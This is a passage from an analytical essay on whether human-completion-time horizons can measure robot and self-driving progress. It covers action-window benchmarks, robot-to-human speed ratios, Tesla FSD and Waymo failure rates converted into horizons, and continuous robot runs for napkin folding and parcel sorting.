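However, the score is hard to interpret. Most people roughly know what a ten-minute task is, but "Level 2" means only that a particular small policy succeeded between 24% and 58% of the time after 20 demonstrations. The levels would also change with a better reference policy or more data. Human completion time would probably rank the tasks by difficulty less accurately for this policy, but the ranking would stay the same when researchers switched to a better policy.

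## Tasks with deadlines, and robots that work slower than people

METR ignores how long an AI system takes to complete a task. This rarely matters in software, because a bug stays the same while a model works on it, but milk on a hot stove keeps heating while a robot plans its next action. Physical tasks therefore often involve three durations that software tests can treat as one: how long a person takes, how long the robot takes and how long the physical process allows.

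Suppose a person can switch off a stove in two seconds, a robot needs 40 seconds, and the milk will boil over in 15. The robot is able to switch off the stove but fails because it is too slow. If the flame were smaller and the milk took a minute to boil over, the robot would succeed, although the human completion time would still be two seconds.

### Action windows

Zhan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal*, call the time that a physical process allows an action window. It opens when an intervention can first succeed and closes when it no longer can. A robot succeeds if it reaches the goal in between:

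$$t_{\text{open}} \le t_{\text{goal}} < t_{\text{close}}$$

The closing time is the moment when the process would have passed the point of no return if nobody had intervened. Without that condition, the window would never close in a successful attempt, because switching off the stove in time stops the milk from boiling over.

In one of the 18 simulated tasks in AWAIT, a benchmark by Zhan and colleagues, a robot must switch off a stove after the milk on it reaches 60°C but before the milk boils over. The milk starts at 40°C and warms by 2.4°C a second. The benchmark's formulas imply that it boils over at about 96°C, which gives the robot 15.2 seconds to switch off the stove. The robot can watch the milk and move its gripper towards the switch before the milk reaches 60°C.

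In another task, a cup is already rolling towards the edge of a table when the trial begins, so there is no time to prepare. The deadline comes 0.78 seconds after the start, when the cup would have fallen five centimeters.

Human completion time is a poor measure of difficulty here. METR averages the times of successful attempts, and every successful catch takes less than 0.78 seconds. If the cup rolled faster, successful catches would be quicker and rarer, so the human completion time would go down as the task became harder for both people and robots.

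### How people and language models did

The tasks in AWAIT differ in how much warning the robot gets. In six of them, the robot starts the time window itself, for example by requesting a code that expires after 30 seconds, and the windows average 21.8 seconds. Six others have visible cues, as the milk does, and their windows average 18.1 seconds. The last six involve sudden events, with windows that average 2.2 seconds.

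Zhan and colleagues tested four programs that let a language model control two robot arms, running each program with two different models. The simulation kept running while the models computed, but the wait for a remote server to begin its reply did not count. In further tests, they divided the computing time by 10 and by 100. Five people controlled the simulated arms by teleoperation, first in real time and then with the simulation slowed by the same factors.

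| | Real time | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI method | 0% | 36.1% | 50.8% |
| People, all tasks | 85.4% | 93.3% | 100% |
| People, sudden events | 67.2% | 79.9% | 100% |

All eight AI combinations scored zero in real time. Some runs completed the early steps before time ran out, but most tasks give no credit for partial progress. People did worst on sudden events. They succeeded every time when the simulation ran 100 times slower, so their main problem was a lack of time rather than the arms or the camera view.

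For one AI method, the order of difficulty changed with computing speed. When GPT-6.1 Sol chose the arms' movements directly and its computing time was counted at a tenth of its actual length, it scored 12% on sudden events and about 30% on the other tasks. When its computing time was counted at a hundredth, it scored 52% on sudden events and about 43% on the others, so the sudden tasks went from hardest to easiest. Many sudden tasks need only a simple movement, such as closing a gripper on a falling ruler, so they are hard mainly for a system that computes slowly.

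### How decisions use up the window

A language model that controls a robot usually looks at the scene, decides what to do, moves the arm and then looks again. If it makes *n* decisions of *d* seconds each after the window opens, and the movements take *m* seconds in total, it can meet a window of *W* seconds only if

$$nd + m < W$$

With GPT-6.1 Sol, the average decision took 12 seconds in the fastest of the four programs and 131 seconds in the slowest. In the milk task, one 12-second decision leaves about three seconds for movement, and a second decision would come too late. In the cup task, if computing were ten times faster, a decision would still take 1.2 seconds, and the cup would already have fallen. If it were 100 times faster, the decision would take 0.12 seconds, leaving 0.66 seconds to move the arm.

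Zhan and colleagues also ran tests in which every decision took a fixed time. In one milk trial with five-second decisions, they told the model that 7.1 seconds remained. It switched off the stove at once and succeeded. If it had looked again first, the two decisions would have taken ten seconds.

In these tests, the eight combinations scored 36% to 63% when each decision took less than 6% of the window, but only 2% to 22% when it took at least 20%. Even short decisions can cause failure. In a game of whack-a-mole, each decision took 0.6 seconds and each mole stayed up for 2.35 seconds, but four of the six moles appeared and disappeared between two of the robot's looks because the robot also spent time moving.

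A model can save time by planning more movements at once. In the task with the expiring code, one program made a single decision, which counted as 4.1 seconds, and wrote a script that entered all the digits without further decisions. But even with computing 100 times faster, the best method scored only about half the available points, so faster chips alone wouldn't be enough.

### Where time limits come from

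Physics sets the deadlines for the milk and the cup, but many jobs have no natural limit. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) had to choose limits for the 60 simulated tasks in *RoboClock*, which are set in laboratories, homes, hospitals, factories and games. For 18 tasks, the limit follows from a physical process. In one, water flows at ten milliliters a second and the robot must close the tap while the volume is between 440 and 500 milliliters, a window of six seconds.

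For eight of the other 42 tasks, the easiest limit comes from a documented time. A robot has 33.7 seconds to use an adrenaline injector because that is how long untrained adults took on average in a simulated emergency. It has 20 seconds to reconnect a ventilator tube because that is the default delay before one ventilator's alarm for missing breaths sounds.

Most of the remaining time limits depend on how fast a robot can move. Zhao and colleagues wrote a controller that reads the exact state of the simulation, and they usually set the limit at four times the length of its slowest run. At the hardest level, the limit is only about 1.25 times that length. In the ventilator task, the controller took 3.14 seconds, so the hardest limit is 3.93 seconds.

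Time limits based on the controller can be stricter than the real task requires. Even at the easiest level, the robot must close a freezer door within 7.3 seconds of an alarm, while the shortest openings in the study that Zhao and colleagues cite lasted 10 to 15 seconds. A robot that took nine seconds would fail the test even though no samples would spoil.

These are some of the main results at the easiest level:

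| | Completed the task | In time, ignoring thinking time | In time, counting thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, after extra training | 12.8% | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.5% | 18.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.8% | 19.0% | 3.0% |

People using teleoperation completed every task and met the time limits in 96% of attempts. π0.5's 8.3% was the best result among more than 30 methods. The two language models completed more tasks but lost most of that advantage because their computation is slower. π0.5 had trained on demonstrations of 45 of the tasks and failed every attempt at the other 15.

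Acting too early was also a problem. In one task, the robot must leave a reel of film in a chemical bath for a stated time. A version of π0.5 had learned from demonstrations with a 12-second bath, and for that bath it lifted the reel about 16 seconds into the trial. When the instruction said 15 seconds, it still lifted the reel at about 16 seconds, three seconds too soon, and failed all ten attempts. It had apparently learned to lift the reel at a fixed point in the trial, regardless of the bath time in the instruction.

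The results also depend on how fast the computers run the models. Gemini 4 Argon met 1.0% of the deadlines when its servers produced 22 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, and 8.2% when they produced 36. This difference in speed would not change METR's time horizon for the model.

Zhao and colleagues tested Gemini 4 Argon at all three levels, which differ only in timing, to check whether shorter time limits make a task harder. With thinking time ignored, its success rate was about 18% at the easy level, 19% at medium and 11% at hard. With thinking time included, the rates were 8.2%, 3.3% and 1.5%, though the speed of the servers may have changed between these runs.

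They also tried six tasks on a real robot arm, and four of these had a time limit of four times as long as a person takes. A person puts a cube in a box in 3.2 seconds, so the limit for that task was 12.8 seconds. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra each placed the cube in all ten attempts, but always took longer than that. Their success rate would be 100% under METR's scoring rules, but is zero when the deadline is applied.

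Slow thinking was only part of the reason. The arm's tool moved at 30 millimeters a second, so it could travel only 38 centimeters before the deadline, including the way down to the cube and back up. The speed setting alone may have made the limit very hard to meet. In another task, the robot had to put a lemon in a basket after a screen turned red, which takes a person 2.1 seconds. Six models had one trial each, and three succeeded, after 46 to 78 seconds. With four of the six, the robot hadn't started moving when the 8.4-second limit passed.

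### No fixed factor between human time and robot time

If robots always took, say, five times as long as people, human completion time could still show whether a robot would meet a deadline. But the factor varies widely. These estimates are from the February 2026 survey by Rivière and Denain, some of them based on videos:

| Task | Robot's time as a multiple of human time |
|---|---|
| Picking warehouse items | About 1 |
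| Folding napkins | 1.7 |
| Making a peanut butter sandwich | 2.5 |
| Sorting parcels | 4 |
| Lacing shoes | 4 to 5 |
| Folding towels | 5 |
| Using a key | 5 |
| Folding jeans | At least 10 |
| Taking out trash | 10 |
| Folding an inside-out T-shirt | 20 |

Any single factor for converting human time to robot time would be badly wrong for some of these tasks. A factor of about 4.5, the best compromise between 1 and 20, would overestimate the robot's time in the warehouse by a factor of 4.5 and underestimate it for the T-shirt by about as much. Differences between robots explain only part of the spread, since the ratio of robot time to human time for Physical Intelligence's robots was at least twice as high for jeans as for towels.

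The napkin figure is also doubtful. It corresponds to 60% of human speed, but the robot folded about 850 napkins in a 24-hour run, or one every 102 seconds. If that is 60% of human speed, a person would need about a minute to fold a napkin.

Newer reports suggest that robots have become faster at some jobs, though the reports rarely include a human time for comparison. The parcel-sorting robot in the survey was about four times slower than an average worker. Xinhua's *China's AI Robots Sort Up to 1,200 Parcels an Hour* (2026) describes robots at a mail center in Guangzhou. If the headline rate is for a single robot, it sorts at most one parcel every three seconds. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that human workers in car factories were still faster than humanoid robots in August.

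Robots are often slow because they learned from slow demonstrations. People move cautiously when they teleoperate a robot, and a policy that copies them also copies their pace. *EgoSpeedUp* (Oh, Domae and Yagi, 2026) compared such demonstrations with videos of people doing the same tasks by hand. The difference in speed varied even within a task. When straightening a rope, the ratio of robot time to human time was about six times as high for approaching the rope as for letting go of it.

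Speeding up every part of a task equally can make a robot less reliable. Oh and colleagues trained a robot to move a small tower of blocks at four times the demonstrated pace, and its success rate fell from 55% to 25%. When they matched each phase to the human pace, success rose to 85%, but the average time fell only from 14.5 to 12.9 seconds. In a rope task, matching the human pace cut the time from 14.8 to 5.6 seconds and raised success from 60% to 80%. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, but the difference between the tasks makes sense, since a quick swing helps straighten a rope and can topple a tower.

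*RePace* (2026) reports a similar result for a robot that stacks cups. Speeding up only selected parts of the movement cut the average time from 41.6 to 21.4 seconds, with one fewer success in 32 attempts. Speeding up the whole movement uniformly cut it only to 26.8 seconds, with three fewer successes. New training can therefore halve a robot's time for a task while the human completion time stays the same, so the factor between the two may not last, even if it was measured for one robot and one task.

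### When slowness does not matter

Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle to using robots. A household robot can fold laundry while its owner is at work, so they think it could be five times slower than a person and still be valuable. A factory robot can make up for slowness by working longer hours. China Daily's *Humanoid robots introduced to Guangzhou parcel-sorting lines for 24/7 operations* (2026) describes robots brought in to work around the clock.

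A robot that works 20 hours a day can match a person's eight-hour shift only if it is no more than 2.5 times slower. Rivière and Denain put the typical gap at three to ten times, so the robot would do 2 to 6.7 hours of human work a day. That may still be worthwhile if the robot is cheap. But the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a battery, so not every robot can work such long hours without a break.

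Extra hours don't help when a robot has to act within a limited time. A robot can take all afternoon to make a sandwich, but it has to take a frying egg off the heat before it burns. Rivière and Denain name timing as one reason cooking is particularly hard, because a robot often can't undo a mistake once the food has burned. A self-driving car also has limited time to respond when another car brakes.

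Slowness can also make a movement fail even when nothing outside the robot imposes a deadline. A rope straightens partly because it swings. If the robot moved at a fifth of the speed, the rope would hang instead of swinging. The robot would then need a different method, which might be harder than the one people use.

On a production line, the other workers and machines determine the time limit. If each station has 30 seconds per car, a robot that needs 60 seconds halves the output of the whole line, unless the factory installs a second robot beside it. RoboClock includes 17 tasks that require a minimum pace, such as sorting blood tubes or restocking a medical cart. The published results that include thinking time show no successes on these tasks.

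Even without a deadline, a slow robot is useful only if it can be left alone. Suppose a robot works five times slower than a person and needs help once per hour of operation. In each hour, it does work that would take a person 12 minutes. If helping it takes five minutes, the robot saves at most seven minutes of a person's time per hour, however long it runs.

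## Driving and continuous robot work stated as horizons

A self-driving car keeps pace with traffic, so a trip takes it about as long as it would take a person. This makes driving easier to state as a time horizon than most robot work, where the robot may take up to 20 times as long as a person. In a preliminary 2025 comparison of several domains, Thomas Kwa found that Tesla's driving software had a horizon roughly similar to that of language models on software tasks, which was then about an hour and a half. But Tesla's horizon had grown only sixfold in three years, doubling about every 14 months, while the software horizons METR measured doubled about every seven.

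### From time between failures to a horizon

METR calculates a horizon from tasks of different lengths. Driving records usually contain only a total distance and a number of failures, so the horizon is calculated from the average time between failures instead. An hour driven without a takeover counts as completing an hour-long task. Suppose a car drives for 100,000 minutes and its driver has to take over 100 times, which is one failure per 1,000 minutes on average. If the risk is the same in every minute, Ord's formula for a constant failure rate converts that average into a horizon for any success rate.

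| Required success rate | Horizon with one failure per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 693 minutes |
| 90% | 105 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 99.99% | 6 seconds |

The 50% horizon of eleven and a half hours is longer than most people drive in a day, but someone who commutes for half an hour each way on 250 days a year, or 15,000 minutes in total, would still have 15 failures a year. If one failure in a hundred were fatal, the commuter would have about a 14% chance of dying each year.

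At 99.99% reliability, the horizon is barely long enough for a car to cross a large junction. To complete hour-long trips that reliably, a car could fail only once in 10,000 hours, which is more than a year of nonstop driving.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon for software, partly because it would need very short tasks, which are hard to design and to time people on. For driving, the 99% horizon is easier to measure than the 50% horizon, because cars make millions of short trips and a company can count how many ten-minute trips go wrong. The 50% horizon requires extrapolation, since hardly anyone drives for 693 minutes without a break.

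A long drive is also more like many short tasks than a single long one, as in METR's example of a thousand separate mathematics problems. Although the drive can't be split between two cars, a junction in the tenth hour is no harder because of what happened in the first. A long driving horizon is therefore evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show much about whether the system could keep track of a complicated piece of work.

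### Takeovers from Tesla's software

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver watches the road. A disengagement is when the driver takes over. Electrek reports that Tesla tracks the miles between disengagements but doesn't share the data, so outsiders rely on Tesla owners' logs of their own drives.

The owners' FSD Community Tracker classes a disengagement as critical if the driver intervened for safety, for example to avoid an accident or stop the car from running a red light. Disengaging because the car is in the wrong lane is non-critical, and a light tap on the accelerator doesn't count as a disengagement. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported roughly one critical disengagement every 340 miles for the latest version.

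Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, extracted the tracker's figures for successive versions. The horizons below assume an average speed of 30 miles per hour and a constant failure rate:

| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 | 3 hours |
| 11.4.4 | 208 | 5 hours |
| 12.6.4 | 209 | 5 hours |
| 13.2.9 | 395 | 9 hours |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 | 24 hours |
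| All of version 14, June 2026 | 1,950 | 45 hours |

For the last row, the 99% horizon is 39 minutes and the 99.99% horizon is 23 seconds. Halving the assumed speed to 15 miles per hour would double every horizon, because the same distances would take twice as long. Roth's trend line, which gives the newest versions the most weight, has a doubling time of just under a year.

The samples behind these figures are small. Electrek counted 40,000 miles on version 13.2.9, which would include only 100 to 120 critical disengagements. Version 14.1 at first seemed to go 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, but that figure came from a handful of early drives, and later version 14 releases did far worse. Roth compared the same drivers on versions 13 and 14 and found no sign that the software had become worse overall. About three quarters of the drivers' records for version 14 contain no critical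 disengagement, so the average depends on relatively few people, and the horizon becomes harder to measure as the software improves.

### Why an hour of driving is a poor unit of difficulty

The length of a drive measures how long the car is exposed to risk, but its difficulty depends on what the car encounters. An hour on a quiet highway may require little more than staying in a lane, while ten minutes in a city can include several difficult turns. If a car failed once per 10,000 minutes on highways and once per 300 minutes in cities, it would fail on 0.6% of hour-long highway trips and 3.3% of ten-minute city trips.

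Tesla has tested FSD on some of these encounters separately. Its *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, covers more than 230,000 tests in six cities, each on a single encounter such as a traffic light or a crosswalk. FSD passed 98.9% of the tests at roundabouts, 99.2% at intersections, 99.7% at crosswalks and 99.9% of those that required yielding to a cyclist. Each encounter probably takes a person a few seconds, yet the failure rate was about 11 times as high for roundabouts as for cyclists. Tesla reports no safety-critical events. The tests resemble METR's tasks more than an hour of driving does, because each has a defined challenge and a pass mark.

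Counting hours instead of miles can also change how dangerous different roads look. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, cites Tesla's estimate that average US drivers have a major collision every 1.5 million miles on highways and every 505,000 miles elsewhere. Per mile, other roads look about three times as dangerous. But if people average 60 miles per hour on highways and 20 elsewhere, both figures come to about 25,000 hours per collision.

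Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on. Tesla acknowledges in its dashboard that it can't adjust the fleet's results for traffic, weather, time of day or how complex the situation was, and that these factors may influence when drivers use FSD. Koopman, a safety researcher, thinks FSD gets the easier miles, and mentions reports that it turns itself off in sun glare. If a driver takes over just before a difficult junction, FSD's record leaves out the junction but includes the easy miles leading up to it.

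The mix of roads also changes over time. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article by a critic of Tesla, reports that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. At the collision rates Koopman cites for average drivers, that shift alone would raise major collisions per mile by about 7%.

### Takeovers and crashes give very different horizons

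A takeover is only a rough sign that the software would have failed, because a nervous driver may take over unnecessarily and a distracted one may miss a mistake.

The horizon is far longer if only crashes count as failures. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD in the US and Canada, or one per 5.3 million miles. At 30 miles per hour, that is a 50% horizon of 14 years of nonstop driving, compared with 45 hours if critical disengagements count as failures. Roth calculates that there are about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major collision. Drivers presumably prevented many crashes by taking over in time, so the 14-year horizon is for the software and an attentive driver together, and the ratio doesn't show that nearly all the disengagements were unnecessary.

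Koopman argues that Tesla's method also misses some crashes. Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was active in the last five seconds before impact, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses a 30-second window for its crash reports. If a driver took over and crashed ten seconds later, Tesla would not count the crash.

Fatal crashes are the hardest failures to turn into a rate. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) used redacted federal records to identify three more fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on. A count of fatal crashes can't be converted into a horizon without the number of miles driven on the same system.

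### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Robotaxis without a driver avoid several of these problems, since nobody in the car chooses the easy miles or corrects mistakes. Tesla's record with them is short. Its first robotaxis in Austin carried human safety monitors, and Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes by mid-January 2026, or about one per 57,000 miles. Tesla began removing the monitors that month. Compton (2026) reports that in July Tesla's AI chief cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents".

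Among the crashes that Tesla reported to NHTSA, Motorhead counted three a month without monitors from May to July, so "notable" evidently excludes some crashes. It counted nine more in August and six in September. The total of 24 in nearly 2 million miles is about one crash per 83,000 miles.

The crash rate may have fallen, although Motorhead sees the rising numbers as a sign that the cars are becoming less safe. If Tesla's 380,000 miles and Motorhead's 2 million count the same kind of driving, there was about one crash per 42,000 miles until July and one per 100,000 in August and September. There have been too few crashes to be confident of a trend in either direction. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, crashed eight times in two months, but this count can't be converted into a horizon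 without the mileage.

Driverless cars can still get human help. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Tesla crash report classed as a remote operator collision. Motorhead found five crashes in which a person was driving the car remotely. In four, the car had stopped or couldn't continue on its own before the remote driver took over. If a remote driver gets the car moving again safely, the incident doesn't appear in crash records, even though the software failed to finish the trip by itself.

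Motorhead found no mention of remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox. Remote staff can also advise a car without driving it, and crash reports don't show how often that happens.

Waymo has far more driverless experience than Tesla. Its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies that about 185 did occur, or one per 1.5 million miles.

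Other studies have found similar advantages. An independent study from July 2026, covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

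These are the horizons that the main figures would give, again at 30 miles per hour:

| System | What counts as a failure | Miles per failure | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD with a driver | Critical disengagement | 1,950 | 45 hours |
| Tesla robotaxi without a monitor | Crash reported to NHTSA | About 83,000 | 1,900 hours |
| Human drivers | Crash in the independent study | 246,000 | 5,700 hours |
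| Waymo | Crash in the independent study | 781,000 | 18,000 hours |
| Waymo | Injury crash | About 1.5 million | 34,000 hours |
| Tesla FSD with a driver | Major collision | 5.3 million | 122,000 hours |

The definitions of failure differ too much to rank the companies using the table. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, Waymo would have had about 350 crashes in 270 million miles, far fewer than the 2,700 reports that it and Zoox have filed since 2021. Some of those reports are Zoox's, but the independent study probably also left out many minor crashes that NHTSA's reports include.

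Waymo's data are the best basis for a horizon because the mileage is large, nobody sits at the wheel, and the independent study applies the same measure to human drivers. On an hour-long trip at 30 miles per hour, the chance of a crash would be about one in 26,000 for Waymo and one in 8,200 for a human driver.

A horizon based on crash data would be for avoiding crashes rather than for driving without help. Kwa wanted to add Waymo to his comparison but found that it published crashes and injuries rather than disengagements. He distrusted a claim of one disengagement per 17,000 miles because he had no precise definition of what counted as a disengagement.

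Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the results may not hold elsewhere. Even 270 million miles is too few to measure the rarest crashes well. A system with one fatal crash per 100 million miles would average 2.7 fatal crashes over that distance, but could have none or six by chance.

### A day of folding napkins

Robots that repeat one job for hours also have a measurable time between failures. In 2025 DYNA Robotics had a pair of robot arms fold napkins for 24 hours. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) describes how the arms took each napkin from a stack, folded it four times and put it in a bin. DYNA reported a 99.4% success rate at 60% of human speed, without human intervention.

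Sources differ on the number of napkins. At the launch, SiliconANGLE (2025) and Allinson (2025), in *Dyna Robotics unveils ‘breakthrough in robust, real-world embodied AI’*, reported more than 700. Pierce, writing two months later, and Rivière and Denain reported more than 850.

If one bad fold counts as a failure, the robot has an even chance of folding 115 napkins in a row:

$$0.994^{115} \approx 0.50$$

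With 850 napkins, the stated speed implies that a person would take about a minute for each, so the 50% horizon is about two hours of human work. With 700 napkins, it would be 2.4 hours. But if a person needs only 15 seconds for the four folds, the horizon drops to 29 minutes. Timing a few restaurant workers would settle how long a person takes.

The success rate is also uncertain because it is based on only five bad napkins (0.6% of 850). If the errors were independent, the true horizon could plausibly be between 50 and 360 napkins. The 99% acceptance rate for DYNA's commercial towels comes from a much larger sample and gives a 50% horizon of 69 towels.

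The napkin run looks far better if only a stoppage counts as failure. At 60% of human speed, 24 hours of folding equals 14.4 hours of human work, and the robot never needed help. That doesn't prove that its 50% horizon is at least 14.4 hours, since a robot with a shorter horizon could have been lucky. If the failure rate is constant and a run of *T* hours has no failures, the 95% lower limit for the horizon is

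$$h_{50} \ge \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 20}\,T \approx 0.23\,T$$

For DYNA's run, this comes to 3.3 hours. The limit also assumes that the company would have published the run even if it had gone badly.

By METR's rule, folding 850 napkins is a one-minute task done 850 times, because the stack could be split among ten robots and one crooked napkin doesn't spoil the next. A continuous run does test whether the robot can recover when a napkin slips or two stick together, which separate trials miss. RoboticsTomorrow (2025) reports DYNA's claim that other models often hit an unrecoverable error after an hour or two.

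### From an hour of parcels to a week

In 2025 Figure showed an uncut, hour-long video of a humanoid robot sorting packages. The robot had to turn each package so that the barcode faced down towards a scanner. Rivière and Denain put its accuracy at over 95%.

Figure's *Scaling Helix* gives an average of 4.05 seconds per package, with about 95% of barcodes facing the right way, but its detailed results report only "above 92%" at that speed and 94.4% for a slower version that took 4.31 seconds. If the robot was four times slower than a worker, as Rivière and Denain estimated, a person would take about one second per package. But Adcock, Figure's chief executive, later said that people average about three seconds, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots complete 24-hour nonstop sorting run*.

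At 95% accuracy, the robot has a 50% chance of getting 13 or 14 packages right in a row. Its 50% horizon is therefore 14 seconds if a person takes one second per package, and 40 seconds if a person takes three. If only a stoppage counts as a failure, the robot succeeded for the whole hour and did between 15 and 45 minutes of human work.

In May 2026 Figure ran a much longer test, which it planned as an eight-hour shift and then extended. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports that the robots sorted more than 28,000 packages in the first 24 hours, with what Adcock called "zero failures". Noqta reports that the run passed 200 hours and roughly 249,560 packages. A person taking three seconds per package would need 208 hours to sort that many. Applying the formula used for the napkins to those 208 hours gives a lower limit of 48 hours for the 50% horizon.

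This horizon would apply to a team of robots, because three robots worked in shifts while the others charged and checked themselves for faults. It also depends on what counts as a failure. If 5% of the barcodes still faced the wrong way, as in 2025, the first 24 hours would have included about 1,400 mistakes, and a horizon based on single packages would still be under a minute. Those mistakes might be acceptable in a warehouse, which can send a misplaced package around again, whereas a stopped robot can block the whole line.

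### Other ways of tracking robots

Few sources state robot progress as a horizon based on human completion time, apart from these conversions and Kwa's one-line estimate of two minutes for making coffee.

Some roboticists prefer to compare robots with each other. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends tournaments such as RoboArena, which calculate Elo ratings from the results, as in chess. This saves money because each trial on a real robot is expensive. Under the usual Elo formula, a robot with a 100-point lead should beat its rival about 64% of the time, but the ratings don't show whether either robot can do a particular task, such as folding a shirt.

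Robocurve, a start-up, wants to measure the capabilities of robots as METR and Epoch AI have done for language models. It has released free software for testing robot models and is building real-world benchmarks for several industries. It argues that whoever builds the trusted measure of robot capability will become the reference for everyone, which suggests that no one has built one yet.

*Robots That Last* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the proposal most closely related to the continuous runs, that long-horizon robotics should aim for persistent autonomy. How long a robot keeps working differs from how long its tasks take people. A robot that folded napkins for a month without help would be very persistent, but each napkin would still take a person a minute or less.

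## Whether one scale can hold software and physical tasks

A single scale for software and physical work only works if tasks have the same order of difficulty for every system it compares. If fixing a certain bug ranks as easier than turning a key, any system that can usually turn the key should fix the bug even more reliably. Otherwise a system's position on the scale doesn't show which tasks it can do.

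### Constant gaps and inversions

The success rates in this table are invented. The constant-gap column applies Ord's half-life formula to a system with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes for software and one minute for physical tasks. The inversion column swaps the success rates of the two physical tasks.

| Task | Human completion time | Success with a constant gap | Success with an inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
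| Fix a small bug | 10 minutes | 93% | 93% |
| Write a short program | 100 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| Turn a key | 6 seconds | 93% | 50% |
| Wipe a table | 1 minute | 50% | 93% |

If the gap is constant, a minute of physical work is as hard as 100 minutes of programming. Multiplying the physical times by 100 turns six seconds into ten minutes and one minute into 100 minutes, and all four tasks then fit the same curve.

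With an inversion, no single factor works for both tasks. The key task is as hard as the 100-minute program, so its time must be multiplied by 1,000, while the time for wiping the table must be multiplied by only 10. An average of the two factors depends on how many tasks of each kind the test contains. With equal numbers, the geometric mean is 100, which is wrong by a factor of ten for both tasks. With nine key tasks for every table task, it is about 630, and with nine table tasks for every key task, it is about 16.

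The mix of tasks can also decide which of two robots looks better. Suppose a second robot turns the key 93% of the time and wipes the table 50% of the time. The robots tie on a test with equal numbers of keys and tables. With nine keys for every table, the second robot scores 89% and the first scores 54%. With nine tables for every key, those scores are reversed.

The key task is harder than the table task for one robot and easier for the other, so no ranking of the two tasks is right for both robots. If the key task were harder for both, researchers could rank the tasks by the robots' own results instead of by human completion time.

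### Horizons in other domains

One argument for a common scale is that horizons can be similar in different kinds of work. In Kwa's preliminary 2025 comparison, the horizons for software, mathematics contests, science questions, questions about videos and Tesla's driving software were roughly alike. The exception was operating a computer by sight, where the horizon was about 100 times shorter. METR reports similar exponential trends across domains, though from different starting levels. If the horizons grew at the same rate, the ratios between them would stay constant, so the same conversion factors would keep working.

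The similarity depends partly on how Kwa timed people. He first published video horizons that were 60 times too long because of a unit error. He also used a video's length as the time a person needs to answer a question about it, although people can skip ahead. When he checked one question about a video at least half an hour long, he thought a person with a searchable transcript could answer it in about three minutes.

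The choice of tasks can also make domains look more alike than they are. In his later note for METR, Kwa writes that benchmark designers mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. If designers in every domain do this, the horizons they measure will tend to fall within the range of tasks they chose.

The growth rates in Kwa's comparison also differed. The horizon for mathematics contests grew about 50-fold in a year, while Tesla's grew only sixfold in three years. If two domains started with equal horizons and grew at those rates, their horizons would differ by a factor of about 27 after one year, so any factor for converting between them would soon be out of date.

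### Coding skill and robot skill

A shared ability would also favor a common scale, and there is some evidence that models that are better at programming are better at controlling robots. Playground publishes a Robot Intelligence Index, which gives robot-control systems Elo-style ratings based on their scores on the same benchmarks. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival by ten:

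$$\text{odds that A outscores B} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$$

The best system in October 2024 was π0, a robot policy from Physical Intelligence, with a rating of about 1,250 points. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 2,051 in November 2026. With a lead of about 800 points, Astra has odds of about 100 to 1 of outscoring π0.

Playground compared these ratings with the average standing of 21 language models on 13 coding benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.81. A correlation of that size typically means that in about four out of five pairs of models, the one that codes better also controls robots better.

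Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 completed all but one of a set of robot tasks on its own in under ten minutes. People working with earlier models had needed 181 minutes for the whole set. Opus failed to put a ball back in its starting position, which people had also found difficult.

The correlation is weaker evidence for a common scale than it may seem. Language models control robots by writing code, so a robot benchmark is partly a coding test. Newer models are also better at almost everything, so two unrelated skills could improve together from one release to the next. And the 21 models don't include specialized robot policies, which may fold laundry well but can't write software.

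Even a perfect correlation between skill at software tasks and skill at physical tasks wouldn't show how to rank the two kinds of task together by difficulty. Students who do well in mathematics tend to do well in French, but that doesn't show whether a particular equation is harder than a particular translation. The correlation also wouldn't show that the tasks people finish sooner are easier for a model.

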